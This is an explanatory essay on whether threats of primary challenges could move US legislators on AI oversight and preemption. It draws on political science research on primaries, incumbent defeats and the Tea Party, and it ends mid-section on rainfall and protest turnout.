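# Primary Challenge Threats as a Way to Move Legislators on AI Safety

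## What a primary threat is and why legislators fear it

In the United States, people who want to run under a party's name compete in a primary election some months before the November general election, and voters choose one of them as the party's nominee. Incumbents, the legislators who already hold the seats, must also win the nomination each time they seek re-election, which is every two years in the House of Representatives and every six in the Senate. Anyone in the same party may run against an incumbent for the nomination, which is called a primary challenge, or "primarying" the incumbent. A primary threat is the prospect of such a challenge, whether or not anyone launches one.

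In many other democracies, party officials or dues-paying members control who can run, so a legislator who defies party leaders has reason to fear them. In the United States, the danger comes from the people who vote in the primary and from the groups and donors able to reach them. Campaigners for AI safety laws have an interest in that fear because, if it can move votes on taxes or immigration, it might also move votes on AI.

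### The rules and the voters

Who may vote in a primary depends on state law. In a closed primary, only voters registered with the party may vote. In an open primary, any voter may choose either party's ballot, but not both. North Carolina's primary, which the elections database Akashic (2026) labels semi-closed, requires party members to use their own party's ballot and lets unaffiliated voters use either.

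In Texas, if no primary candidate reaches half the vote, the top two face each other in a runoff some weeks later. Two House Democrats lost runoffs there in May 2026 (Ballotpedia, 2026). An incumbent can't count on first-round supporters to vote again. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, drew more than 900,000 votes in March 2026 but only about 500,000 in the May runoff, according to PBS's *all the republicans trump has unseated so far this year* (2026).

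California and Washington don't hold party primaries for Congress. All the candidates appear on one ballot, and the top two advance to November even if they belong to the same party. Louisiana used a similar all-party ballot for its House seats in 2026, but held that vote in November, with runoffs in December. *State Reps. Pat Moore, Gabe Firment advance to 5th District runoff* (LaRose and Thorington, 2026) describes how a large number of Republican candidates from the Monroe area let a Democrat from Monroe and a Republican from the middle of the state take the two runoff places. A threat from inside the party is probably weaker under such rules, because an incumbent whom the party's activists dislike can seek votes from people outside the party, who can't vote in a closed primary.

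Primary threats matter most in safe seats, where one party is almost sure to win in November and the primary decides who serves. *Anticipating Trouble* (Kamarck and Wallner, 2018) attributes the growth in such seats to like-minded voters clustering together and to computer-assisted drawing of district lines. Even in the Democratic wave of November 2026, the party's net gain was at least 45 House seats, about a tenth of the chamber. State legislators also rarely lose in November. Ballotpedia's *Incumbents defeated in state legislative elections, 2024* lists 134 who lost that year's general elections, 2.9 percent of those running. By comparison, an average of 161 lost primaries in each election year from 2010 through 2024, according to *Republican incumbents lost primaries at twice the race of democrats* (Ryan, 2026).

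Far fewer people usually vote in a party's primary than in the November general election. Senator Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, complained in 2014 that primary voters are the tenth of the public at either extreme, though that was an estimate, not a measurement. In 2026 the leader of North Carolina's state senate, Phil Berger, lost his primary by 23 votes out of 26,247, in a district of roughly 200,000 people. A congressman told the political scientist Richard Fenno in the 1970s, "You can win with 25,000 zealots," and a group that size can also defeat an incumbent.

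### From one vote to the next

The most visible effect a primary challenge can have is to remove the incumbent. Al Wynn, a Maryland Democrat, had voted to authorize the Iraq War, and in 2008 Donna Edwards campaigned on that vote and beat him in the primary. *Getting Primaried* (Boatright, 2009), a study of nearly four decades of congressional primaries, reports that outside groups spent $1.2 million on her side. Edwards kept the seat for her party. In a nearby district that year, a conservative challenger beat the moderate Republican incumbent, Wayne Gilchrest, in the primary and then lost the general election to a Democrat.

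A failed challenge can also have an effect. Marge Roukema of New Jersey and Sherwood Boehlert of New York, both moderate Republicans, survived challengers backed by the Club for Growth, a group that funds economic conservatives, but later retired. Boatright thinks it is possible that the challenges led them to retire sooner.

A primary threat may influence a legislator even if nobody carries it out. In 2009 Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, was negotiating with Democrats over health care when conservatives began to talk of a primary challenge. He became less willing to compromise, and some commentators attributed this to the talk of a challenge. That October, Boatright compared such threats to an outside version of the party whips, the officials who round up votes in Congress. Threats alone cost less than actual challenges, but their effect is harder to prove, since nobody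 knows what Grassley would have done without one.

For a threat to change policy, several things have to happen in order:

1. The legislator casts a roll-call vote, one that the clerk records by name.
2. A group that cares about the subject notices the vote and tells its members or donors.
3. A credible challenger comes forward, or a donor lets it be known that money is waiting for one.
4. The legislator concludes that the vote has raised the chance of losing the nomination.
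5. The next time the subject comes up, the legislator votes differently.

In 2026, five Republican state senators in Indiana lost their primaries after voting to block a congressional map that President Trump wanted. Trump had endorsed their opponents. The five never changed their votes, so if the defeats changed any votes, they were those of other legislators who were watching.

The fourth step can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance of losing the nomination if the legislator sticks to the unpopular position, *q* the chance after switching, *L* how much the legislator wants to keep the seat, and *c* what the legislator gives up by switching. Switching is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*. A danger unrelated to the vote, such as old age or a scandal, gives no leverage because it raises *p* and *q* alike. The value of *c* can be large on a cross-pressured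 vote, where most of a legislator's primary voters want one thing and most general-election voters another, because giving in to primary voters loses support in the general election. Donors, party leaders and the legislator's own convictions also add to *c*.

The sequence can fail at any step. Kamarck and Wallner report that congressional leaders arrange the agenda so that members don't have to vote on questions that would anger their base. They add that much business now passes in large combined bills, so a member's vote reveals little about their position on any one provision. Leaders also try to disrupt the second step. Before votes on bills that included money for Planned Parenthood, the abortion provider, Republican leaders asked anti-abortion groups to support the bill or keep quiet, so that the vote wouldn't count against members on the groups' scorecards.

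Finding a credible challenger is harder than finding money. "I'd rather run against a millionaire than a state senator," one congressman told Kamarck and Wallner, because the state senator knows how to campaign. The challenger also needs primary voters who are already unhappy. Challengers usually come from a party's flank rather than its center. Casey Burgat, who directs a legislative affairs program at George Washington University, said in the Washington Examiner's *Crenshaw loss and other early primaries show warning signs for incumbents* (2026) that "The challengers never come from the moderate side of the primary," though Boatright found three Republicans challenged from the center in 2008 alone. A cause that belongs to neither party's flank therefore starts with fewer ready supporters.

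A legislator who fears a primary challenge may also offer something other than a vote, such as cosponsoring a bill. After Bernie Sanders's strong run for president in 2016, sixteen Democratic senators cosponsored his bill for government health insurance for all, at a time when nobody planned to act on it.

### How often incumbents lose

Boatright studied House and Senate primaries from 1970 to 2008 and counted a challenge as serious if it held the incumbent below 75 percent of the vote. Of 7,828 House incumbents seeking another term, 723 (9.2 percent) faced a serious challenge, and only 4.0 percent fell below 60 percent of the vote. In the Senate, 59 of 524 (11.3 percent) faced one. Kamarck and Wallner report that 65 percent of members seeking reelection since 1970 have had a competitive primary, but they don't define "competitive," so Boatright's count is safer to use.

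Most of these challenges had little to do with how the incumbent voted. Boatright sorted them by motive using two standard almanacs of American politics, which gave no usable reason for about 30 percent of them. Scandal or doubts about competence accounted for 27.2 percent of the serious challenges, and for half of those in which the incumbent got less than half the vote. Only 1.4 percent of Republican incumbents faced an ideological challenge from the right, and 0.8 percent of Democrats faced one from the left. Including single-issue challenges and challenges from the center raises those figures to 2.0 and 1.5 percent.

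Primary challenges over a single issue, the kind that would punish a legislator for one vote, used to happen to at most one incumbent in fifty. Of the seven that Republicans faced over national issues from 2004 to 2008, five were about immigration, which the party's voters were already angry about. Boatright found no upward trend in ideological challenges through 2008, though the data end just before the Tea Party revolt among Republicans.

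Primary defeats are rarer still. Kamarck and Wallner estimate that 2.8 percent of members seeking reelection since 1970 have lost their primaries, which looks high compared with recent House results. Four House members, or about 1 percent, lost primaries in 2018, according to Brookings' *Even the perceived threat of a primary alters behavior in Congress*.

2026 was a bad year for incumbents. NPR's *A tumultuous congressional primary season closes with record departures and defeats* (2026) counted 13 members of Congress who lost primaries, 11 in the House and two in the Senate. Louisiana's House primaries, postponed to November 3, added no one to that count. WBRZ's *Incumbents keep 4 Congressional seats, two districts headed to run-off elections* (2026) reported that four incumbents kept their seats and two districts went to runoffs. The 11 House members who lost were roughly 3 percent of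 those who sought another term, though National Journal's *Measuring the anti-incumbent wave* (2026) counted 12 House losses.

Seven of the 11 were Democrats, which ties 2012 as the party's worst year this century, according to Axios' *Older Democrats walloped by midterms anti-establishment revolt* (2026). In earlier years with such losses, new maps drawn after a census had often put incumbents in the same district, but that explains only one of the seven losses in 2026. The explanations in Ballotpedia's account of the 11 races include redistricting, age, endorsements and an ethics investigation, but not AI policy.

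State legislators run a similar risk. After the 2026 primaries, Ryan counted 180 defeats among the 5,064 incumbents who ran, or 3.6 percent. Republicans lost at twice the rate of Democrats (4.6 against 2.3 percent). Since 2010, more incumbents had lost only in 2012 (197) and 2022 (229), both after redistricting. The rate was much higher in some states. In Wyoming, 14 of 54 incumbents lost, all of them Republicans.

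### Why the fear exceeds the frequency

Kamarck and Wallner tried to explain why members of Congress worry so much about something that seldom happens. They reviewed earlier research and then talked informally with sitting members, whom they mostly quote anonymously. A Democrat from a very safe district told them, "Like most members, I'm more concerned about a primary." Another said Republicans "live in mortal fear of being primaried."

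Part of their answer is that the defeats that do occur are memorable and hard to predict. Eric Cantor was House majority leader when he lost in 2014, and Joe Crowley headed the House Democratic caucus when he lost in 2018. If leaders like them can lose, a backbencher has little reason to be reassured by the average rate of defeat. Members also believe that even a primary they win will hurt them in November, and the rate of primary defeats does not measure that harm. Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas beat a challenger from the left in 2010, lost the general election, and blamed the $21 million of negative advertising that came with the primary.

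The other part is that members think they can do something about it. No member can stop a national swing against the party, but the primary electorate is small enough to court. So when a colleague loses a primary, other members look for a mistake the colleague made. One member's first remark about Crowley was that he had moved out of the district. Members told Kamarck and Wallner that they go home every weekend, help constituents deal with federal agencies, and keep outside groups friendly or at least silent.

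Some legislators also seem to change how they vote when they fear a primary. Kamarck and Wallner compared Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell with Rand Paul, his more conservative Kentucky colleague. Leaving out unanimous votes, the two agreed 71 percent of the time in 2011–2012, 85 percent in the two years around McConnell's 2014 primary, and 67 percent in the two years after. Orrin Hatch of Utah followed the same pattern more sharply. His Club for Growth rating was 53 percent in 2007, 97 in 2010, when his Utah colleague Bob Bennett lost the party's nomination, and 99 in 2011, just before Hatch's own primary. By 2014 it had dropped to 44.

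These two senators were picked because they fit the pattern. The bills before the Senate also changed between Congresses, and McConnell became majority leader in 2015. Still, Hatch's swing is hard to explain by the agenda alone. It also suggests that the effect wears off after the primary. That matters less for a campaign that needs one vote on one bill, since a law stays in force after legislators stop fearing a primary.

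Another possible explanation for the low rate of defeats is that incumbents yield to pressure in time, which would make their fear reasonable. Kamarck and Wallner lean this way, concluding that "members are good at their jobs." The Brookings commentary on their study allows for either possibility, that members misjudge the risk or that their precautions work, and interviews can't show which is true. The difference may not matter much at first to someone making threats, but a fear based on misjudgment could fade if enough threats don't lead to defeats.

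### AI oversight and preemption

AI oversight here means laws that require AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents, or undergo audits. A legislator who supports it has to sponsor or vote for such a bill, and perhaps stand by it when companies ask for changes. A data-center moratorium, which temporarily bans building the large computing sites that run AI, is a different demand, although a candidate may campaign on both.

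Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject even if it has passed few rules on that subject itself. A broad AI preemption law would cancel existing state oversight and prevent states from adding more. Unless Congress replaced that oversight with federal duties, neither level of government would oversee developers.

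Passing an oversight bill and blocking preemption take different numbers of votes. An oversight bill needs a majority in both chambers of a legislature and usually a governor's signature. Opponents of preemption need to stop it at only one point, and most bills in the US Senate require 60 of 100 votes to advance, so 41 senators can normally block one. But congressional leaders can also put preemption into a large spending or defense bill, and then there may be no separate roll call on AI to punish legislators for.

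## What studies of votes and surveys of legislators show

A campaign that needs 41 senators, or a majority in a state legislature, has to know how far a primary threat moves an ordinary member. Orrin Hatch moved sharply toward the Club for Growth before his 2012 primary, but he is only one senator. Political scientists have looked for similar shifts in the records of thousands of legislators, and most have found little or none, although researchers who ask legislators directly find that many fear a primary challenge.

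### Did primaries push Congress apart?

If primary voters pull legislators toward a party's flank, members should have moved that way when their states first adopted primaries. Hirano, Snyder and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Primary Elections and Partisan Polarization in the U.S. Congress*, using seven states that began requiring primaries for congressional nominations between 1938 (Utah) and 1976 (Indiana). They used DW-NOMINATE, which scores members of Congress from roughly −1 (left) to 1 (right) based on their recorded votes, and measured how much further from the center each member was than the party's average.

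House members from the seven states moved toward the center by 0.078 on the scale, about three times the standard error. Senators from those states also moved toward the center, by 0.043, but that shift is small enough to be due to chance.

Low primary turnout was another suspected cause of extreme voting by legislators, since smaller primary electorates are supposed to be more extreme. Exit polls from presidential primaries supported that assumption. But Hirano and colleagues compared each state with itself over time, from 1948 to 2006, and found that senators did not vote more extremely when primary turnout was lower.

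They also tested whether extremism wins votes by comparing senators from the same state and party, who face much the same primary voters but often have different records. A senator who was a tenth of a point more extreme than a colleague got almost exactly the same share of the primary vote and about 1.4 percentage points less in the general election. The primary estimate is imprecise, though, and doesn't rule out an advantage of about 1.5 points for the more extreme senator.

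Finally, they listed 50 moderate senators who served more than one term between 1969 and 2008, 25 from each party. Five left because they lost a primary, ten because they lost a general election, and 21 retired. Some of the 21 may have retired to avoid a likely defeat, as Marge Roukema and Sherwood Boehlert may have done in the House.

This evidence concerns whether primaries drove the parties apart. A campaign for an AI law needs to know whether a particular legislator who feels threatened will change a particular vote. Primaries could do little to polarize Congress and still give a group leverage over a few members.

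### What incumbents do after a challenge

In a 2019 study of House members who had beaten a primary challenger from their party's flank between 2000 and 2012, Caitlin Jewitt and Sarah Treul compared the members' votes in the next Congress with their earlier ones. According to the summary in Fowler and Fu's *Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?* (2026), majority-party members voted with their party less often afterward, while minority-party members showed no change.

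This counterintuitive result makes sense because a majority party's bills are usually bargains among its own members, so a member who wants to look ideologically pure can vote against them for not going far enough. For minority members, voting against the bill also means voting with their party. Consistent with this, Jewitt and Treul found that minority members stuck closer to their party on the most important votes.

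Richard Barton, a political scientist then finishing his doctorate at Cornell, looked instead at cosponsorship, or adding one's name to another member's bill. Members who had faced a more ideologically extreme primary challenger cosponsored fewer bills with members of the other party. His example is Kurt Schrader, an Oregon Democrat whom the Lugar Center ranked the tenth most bipartisan House member in 2013–2014. Schrader faced a challenger from the left in 2014 and in every later election. His rank fell to 50th, then 59th, then into the high 90s, and he still lost his primary in 2022.

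Studies of senators have reached different results. *Getting "Primaried" in the Senate* (Meyer 2022) found that senators with a primary challenger voted more often with their party's leadership, and that the shift was largest when the challenger was strong. *Assessing U.S. Senators' Response to a Competitive Primary Challenge* (Tarkenton 2021), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, found no statistically significant change. It measured how often senators who won reelection between 1970 and 2012 voted with their party in the Congress before the election and the one after. It counted a primary as competitive if the senator got less than 75 percent of the vote, the same threshold Boatright used.

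Senators who had survived a competitive primary became 1.33 points less loyal to their party, relative to other senators, before Tarkenton accounted for any other factors (468 cases). With the state's politics, majority status and other factors included, they became 1.20 points more loyal (363 cases), and with campaign spending also included, 1.97 points more loyal (316 cases). None of the three figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. The last has a standard error of 2.45, so it is also consistent with a real rise of six points. Moving into the majority party made a much larger difference, nearly five points.

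Part of the disagreement comes from what these researchers measured and when. Party loyalty is a poor measure of pressure from the flank, because a frightened member may respond by voting with the party or by rebelling against it, depending on who holds the majority. According to Fowler and Fu, Meyer's senators changed in the months before their primaries, while Tarkenton looked at the two years after the election, when a senator's next primary is furthest away. Tarkenton also counted challenges of every kind, including those over scandal or competence, which members can't answer by voting with the party more often.

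### The threat that works and leaves no trace

A deeper problem with all studies of challenged incumbents is that they can miss threats that worked. An incumbent who gives a threatening group what it wants may never face a challenger, and the researcher then records that legislator as unthreatened. The incumbents who do face challengers include many who refused to change their positions.

Hirano and colleagues express this in two equations, where *T* is the underlying threat in a state, *C* is the competition the incumbent actually faces in the primary, and *N* is how far toward the flank the incumbent votes. *a*, *b* and *g* are constants, and *u* and *e* stand for everything else, such as a personal feud.

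*C* = *aT* − *gN* + *u*

*N* = *bT* + *e*

The first line means that competition rises with the threat and falls as the incumbent moves toward the flank, which Hirano and colleagues call the scare-off effect. The second means that incumbents move toward the flank when the threat is greater. Putting the second line into the first gives

*C* = (*a* − *gb*)*T* − *ge* + *u*

Suppose that one more unit of threat would add ten points to a challenger's vote if the incumbent did nothing (*a* = 10), but the incumbent responds by moving two steps toward the flank (*b* = 2), and each step takes five points off the challenger (*g* = 5). Then *a* − *gb* is zero. The threat changed how the incumbent voted, but the primary returns look the same as if there had been no threat.

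The −*ge* term is a bigger problem. Incumbents who stay closer to the center than their situation warrants have a negative *e*, and they draw extra competition. A simple comparison can therefore show that challenged incumbents are more moderate, and a careless reader could conclude that challenges make legislators moderate. The error can also go the other way if a legislator sees a challenger coming and moves in advance.

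Hirano and colleagues estimated the primary threat senators face by looking at how often their states' primaries for lesser statewide posts, such as auditor and treasurer, were contested. Voters care less about ideology in those primaries, and incumbents have less room to head off a rival through their votes. If a state's primaries for those posts are often contested, its senators presumably have more to fear, but senators in such states did not vote much differently. When each state was compared with itself over time, a large rise in contested primaries (two standard deviations) went with a shift in senators' voting toward their party's flank of less than 0.16 of a standard deviation. Even the upper end of the margin of error was only a third of a standard deviation. However, a contested primary for state treasurer is weak evidence about whether a group is ready to fund a challenger to a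 senator over one vote.

In *The primary threat* (2022), Barton tried to estimate the threat itself, which he defined as the share of the vote that a challenger from the flank could expect to win, whether or not one ran. His forecast, described in *Congress is polarized. Fear of being 'primaried' is one reason* (2022), depends on how such challengers did that year across the party and in similar districts. When Schrader had a hard primary in 2020, for example, his challenger's vote share went into the estimate for Peter DeFazio, a Democrat from a very similar Oregon district.

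Barton studied 1,360 legislators from 1980 to 2016 and concluded that the growing threat of primary challenges explained about a quarter of the fall in cosponsorship across party lines, about equally in both parties. That is a far larger effect than anyone has found in roll-call votes. Only 60 or 70 members face a primary challenge in a given election, so most of the effect must come from members who saw others being challenged.

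The design is clever, but the estimate of a quarter is probably too high. Challengers from the flank did better over these decades, while Congress became more partisan for many other reasons, so a forecast that rises with the national trend will include some of the effect of those other causes. Cosponsorship is also easy to give up, because a member can stop signing the other party's bills without changing whether any of them pass.

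### Before and after primary day

The most precise estimates come from comparing votes cast before and after primaries. States hold their congressional primaries on different dates, mostly from March to September, so for much of an election year some members have secured the nomination and others haven't. Fowler and Fu used about 8 million individual votes from 1995 to 2022 to compare members of the same party voting on the same bills, some before their primaries and some after. They also compared each member with that member's own record in the same Congress, so differences between members in conviction or type of district cannot explain the result.

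The study counted a vote as extreme if a Republican voted on the conservative side or a Democrat on the liberal side, which is true of 78 percent of votes in the House. After the primary, House members cast such votes 0.23 percentage points less often, and senators 0.69 points less often. For a typical House member, that is a change in about one vote in 430.

Republicans are 55 percentage points more likely than Democrats to take the conservative side in a House vote. If members of both parties always voted as they do after their primaries, each party would move 0.23 points toward the other, shrinking the gap by roughly 1 percent.

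The effect is larger where one would expect it to be:

| Members, before compared with after their primaries | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 points | 0.69 points |
| No primary challenger | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Primary challenger | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| Challenger who raised more than $50,000 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Such a challenger, from the incumbent's flank | 0.91 | 1.21 |

Most of the differences between these groups are within the margin of error, so they are better read as a pattern than as separate findings. Even the largest House figure amounts to about one vote in 110.

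Two other results are discouraging for anyone hoping to use a threat. First, members did not vote more extremely just before the deadline for challengers to enter the race, when doing so would make most sense as a way to scare off a rival. House members shifted slightly toward the flank after the deadline, when they knew whom they were facing, and shifted back after the primary. Second, in the Senate the effect did not appear on bills that the majority party had made a priority. That difference from other bills was the only one of 28 comparisons between types of members or bills to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a threat would be weakest on the big party bills to which leaders could attach AI preemption.

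Fowler and Fu acknowledge that they did not measure what would happen if nobody had to fear a primary. A House member who wins in May will face another primary in two years. Members may also keep positions they took early in their careers with primary voters in mind, because switching looks bad. Both would make the change on primary day smaller than the full effect of the fear. To check the first possibility, Fowler and Fu looked at members who were unlikely to run again, given their age and district. The effect among them was only slightly larger.

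The evidence is consistent with primary threats seldom changing votes, but also with members having settled their positions long ago and rarely needing to adjust. The difference matters for a new issue such as AI oversight. Legislators' positions on guns or abortion are old and public, but few members have cast many recorded votes on AI oversight. Because fewer have a record to protect, pressure might move them more easily than the averages from 1995 to 2022 suggest, though nobody has tested this.

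### Fear of punishment and who punishes

Surveying legislators avoids part of the problem, since they can report fears that never came true. In *Rejecting Compromise* (2020), Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong surveyed state legislators and city officials about "half-loaf" compromises, which move policy only part of the way toward what the legislator wants. If the tobacco tax is $1 a pack and a legislator wants $2, a bill for $1.50 is a half-loaf compromise. A legislator who cared only about the policy would always accept it, yet between 13 and 23 percent of those surveyed rejected such compromises.

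*Legislators Reject Half-Loaf Compromises Because They Fear Voter Retribution* estimates that state legislators who think voters are very likely to punish a compromise are 21 percent less likely to vote for it. It reports a similar effect among local officials. The belief may be partly an excuse, since legislators who dislike a bill may also tell themselves that voters hate it.

*Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment* reports that legislators mostly feared punishment for compromise from primary voters, rather than from general-election voters or donors. The researchers questioned legislators in person at the 2017 meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures. Legislators thought primary voters would rather see a compromise bill die, and acted accordingly. House votes from 2011 to 2015 fit this account. Republicans whose districts had more supporters of the Tea Party, the conservative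 protest movement, were more likely to oppose compromise bills.

In the survey experiments in *Voter Punishment Is Rare but Real*, most voters, including most primary voters, rewarded a legislator for compromising. The voters who punished the legislator were primary voters of the same party who opposed that particular compromise. They made up about a third of a legislator's primary voters in the sample. In *A Recipe for Gridlock*, Anderson's university put the group at typically about 15 percent of voters.

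Anderson and colleagues think legislators have some reason to fear primary voters, even if two-thirds of those voters don't punish compromise. A small group can recruit a challenger or persuade less attentive voters that the incumbent betrayed them, and some of its members will decide their vote on that issue alone. Different minorities also dislike different compromises, so a legislator who accepts ten of them could offend ten separate groups that together decide a primary.

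Refusing a compromise can hurt the advocates' own cause. *Rejecting Compromise* opens with the San Rafael Swell, an area of canyons in eastern Utah that everybody involved wanted to protect. In 2000 Chris Cannon, a conservative Republican, introduced a bill to create a National Conservation Area there, with support from the county and the Clinton administration. The Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance opposed the bill because it fell short of full wilderness status, and the group's allies in the House offered amendments to strengthen it. One attempt to soften an amendment passed by 212 to 211, with the Speaker casting the deciding vote. Another amendment, a ban on off-highway vehicles in some areas, passed without being softened. Cannon then withdrew the bill, and the area did not get wilderness protection until 2019.

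The case shows what can be lost by holding out, though the book doesn't attribute anyone's vote to a primary threat. The researchers tested private negotiation as a remedy by asking state legislators to imagine negotiating either in private or in public. Those who imagined a private meeting were more willing to compromise. An organization that watches every step of a negotiation, ready to publish each concession, would presumably make a deal less likely.

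### Working out what a vote costs

Legislators have to please both primary and general electorates. In *The Electoral Challenge of Balancing Primary and General Electorates*, a working paper, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong (2023) also try to calculate which matters more. They start by measuring how much a voter's agreement helps the incumbent. This "effect of alignment" is the incumbent's margin over the challenger among voters who agree with the incumbent's position, minus the margin among voters who disagree.

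The change in margin from voting yes instead of no is then

change in margin = effect of alignment × (share who support the bill − share who oppose it)

If every voter supported the bill, a yes vote would move all of them from disagreeing with the incumbent to agreeing, and the incumbent would gain the full effect. If voters were evenly split, the vote would please as many as it angered, and the margin would not change.

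To estimate the effect, Anderson and colleagues surveyed more than 13,000 Americans online in July 2021. They asked each person's views on 12 issues, then described an imaginary senator from the same party as one of the person's real senators. The senator had voted on three of the issues, and the researchers randomly chose whether all three votes matched the person's views or all three went against them. Respondents then chose between the senator and a rival in either a primary or a general election, with the type of election assigned partly at random and partly by how they usually vote.

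Agreement with an incumbent's votes was worth 0.890 in the primary, or 89 points of margin, and 0.529 in the general election. The gap was clearest among people who vote in both elections (0.899 against 0.480), so the same people care more about an incumbent's votes when choosing between two candidates of one party, and the gap is not due to primary voters being more demanding. In the Institute for Policy Research's *Do U.S. Elections Have a Primary Problem?* (2025), Harbridge-Yong attributes this to voters needing other information when party labels can't help them choose.

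In a cross-pressured vote, primary voters might support a bill by 70 to 30 percent while general-election voters oppose it by 55 to 45.

| Electorate | Support minus oppose | Effect of alignment | Change in margin from voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40 | 0.890 | +35.6 points |
| General | 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 | 0.529 | −5.3 points |

The gain in the primary is nearly seven times the loss in November, so by the researchers' rule the senator should side with the primary voters. The rule favors the November voters only when the general electorate is more than about 1.7 times as lopsided as the primary electorate (0.890 divided by 0.529).

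The rule doesn't account for how close each election is, though, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose this senator would win the primary 70–30 after a yes vote. After a no vote the margin falls from 40 points to 4.4, and the senator still wins, by about 52 to 48. Suppose the senator would also win in November by 52 to 48 after a no vote. After a yes vote the margin falls from 4 points to −1.3, and the senator loses. The senator therefore wins both elections by voting no, even though a no vote reduces the primary margin by more than a yes vote reduces the November margin. In a safe seat, the senator can lose those points in November and still win, so a yes vote is the safer choice. This is one more reason that primary threats matter most in safe seats.

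The real numbers are surely smaller, because respondents saw the senator's votes on a page with little else to distract them. The three votes also all pointed one way, and in a pilot study one issue had a much weaker effect than three. Anderson and colleagues reran their calculations with effects of 0.350 and 0.250, which would change the example to a gain of 14 points and a loss of 2.5 points.

They then applied the formula to opinion on 21 issues in a 2016 survey of 64,600 people, for every sitting senator. In 72 percent of the 2,100 senator-issue pairs, majorities of primary and general-election voters were on the same side. In 84 percent of the remaining 596 pairs, the senator had more to gain from siding with primary voters. Much of that comes from primary voters being more united. With the two effects set equal, the figure is still 73 percent.

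Senators' votes lean the same way, though less strongly. On eight roll calls that matched the survey's questions, cross-pressured senators sided with their primary voters 66 percent of the time. A ten-point rise in support among primary voters went with a four-point rise in the chance of a yes vote, while opinion in the general electorate made no detectable difference. Some of this agreement must come from conviction, since senators who came up through a party tend to agree with its voters. The small shifts that Fowler and Fu found after primary day suggest that conviction, or at least habit, explains much of it.

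### When both electorates want the same thing

Most polls put AI rules with the 72 percent, because voters of both parties lean toward regulating the companies. In a hypothetical case where primary voters favor an oversight bill by 70 to 30 and general-election voters favor it by 68 to 32, the experiment's estimates imply that a yes vote is worth 35.6 points of margin in the primary and 19 points in November. The legislator then faces no trade-off between the two elections, so the cost of switching, *c*, in the previous section's inequality no longer includes lost votes in the general election.

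Taken literally, this means that no threat should be necessary, because legislators who wanted to keep their seats would already support the bill. When they don't, the most likely reason is that agreeing with voters on AI wins them almost no votes. Anderson and colleagues took their issues from a survey that covered topics such as guns, abortion and immigration, on which many voters have firm views and parties have fought for decades. A voter can favor AI rules in a poll without considering them when voting. If the effect of agreement on AI were 0.02 instead of 0.890, the same 70–30 majority would move the primary margin by 0.8 points, which a large donor or an annoyed party leader could easily outweigh.

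A campaign that works through primaries therefore has little to gain from persuading more people to favor oversight. Raising support from 70 to 80 percent widens the gap from 0.40 to 0.60, an increase of half, while getting voters to know and care how the incumbent voted could multiply the effect many times. *Issues, Endorsements, and Vote Choice*, which surveyed 31,254 people in four waves across 27 congressional districts during the 2024 elections, argues that primary voters have trouble picking candidates who agree with them because the party label gives no clue. The lack of a useful label makes a known vote count for more in a primary, but also makes the vote harder for voters to learn about. Someone has to pay to inform them, and companies that oppose a bill can pay for competing messages.

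Both electorates may also agree on the principle but disagree about the bill. Suppose that 70 percent of primary voters want AI oversight, but 30 of those 70 oppose a particular compromise because they think it is too weak. Together with the 30 percent who never wanted oversight, they form a 60 to 40 majority against the bill. The gap between support and opposition is then −0.20, and at the experiment's estimate a yes vote loses a legislator 17.8 points in the primary. An advocacy group could produce that result by itself if it told its supporters to punish votes for the compromise, even where most voters wanted oversight.

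## The Tea Party, 2009–2014

Most of the legislators in those studies faced no organized campaign, which may be one reason the average effects are so small. After 2009, Republicans in Congress did face one from the Tea Party, whose supporters protested against bank bailouts, federal spending and President Obama's health law. The movement entered Republican primaries within about a year of its first rallies. Its record gives a better idea of what organized activists can achieve through pressure, and what they can lose.

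### From rallies to primaries

In February 2009 Rick Santelli, an editor at the business channel CNBC, attacked the government's plan to refinance mortgages and called on air for a "Chicago Tea Party," a reference to the 1773 Boston protest against British taxes. A few small protests followed. On April 15, the day federal tax returns are due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people went to more than 500 rallies around the country.

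The sociologist Theda Skocpol and her coauthor Vanessa Williamson interviewed activists and found that many local groups began when strangers met at Tea Party rallies. Members then held regular meetings and recruited their neighbors. Skocpol and Williamson expected the groups to keep their influence by volunteering and raising money in Republican primaries, according to Harvard Magazine's *Vanessa Williamson and Theda Skocpol study Tea Party conservatism* (2012).

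The national organizations that spoke for the movement were run by different people, whom local activists neither elected nor controlled (Scholars Strategy Network, 2011). FreedomWorks and the Club for Growth had campaigned for lower taxes and spending for years before 2009. Tea Party Express, which ran bus tours and a campaign fund, came out of a committee that Republican consultants had set up. Amy Kremer, who later took up AI as an issue, chaired Tea Party Express for several years.

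Local activists and the national groups also wanted different things. Most local activists thought older Americans had earned their Social Security and Medicare, and were angry about Medicaid, food stamps and college grants for people they saw as freeloaders. The national groups had long wanted to shrink Social Security and Medicare too. The national groups didn't always agree with each other on candidates either. In 2010 FreedomWorks endorsed 113 Republican candidates for the House and Tea Party Express endorsed 138, but only 55 names were on both lists.

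Three senators who began the 2010 election cycle as Republicans failed to win renomination. They included Bob Bennett of Utah, who had voted for the bank bailout and lost at his party's state convention. Another Republican, Mike Lee, took his seat. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska lost her primary to a challenger backed by Tea Party Express but won in November as a write-in candidate.

Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania had voted for Obama's economic stimulus and faced a primary challenge from Pat Toomey, a former president of the Club for Growth. In April 2009 he became a Democrat, saying that he wouldn't let Republican primary voters judge his record. The Senate later passed the health law with exactly the 60 votes it needed, including Specter's. He might have voted for it as a Republican, but no Republican senator did, so the primary threat probably helped Democrats pass the law that the Tea Party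 most hated. Specter lost the Democratic primary a year after switching parties, and Toomey won the seat back for the Republicans.

### The rain on April 15

Conservative districts tend to have both larger conservative protests and more conservative representatives, so comparing districts with big and small rallies doesn't show whether protests change anything. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to get around this problem. Fewer people attend a rally in the rain, and among counties where April rain is equally likely, which ones get it on a particular day is a matter of chance.

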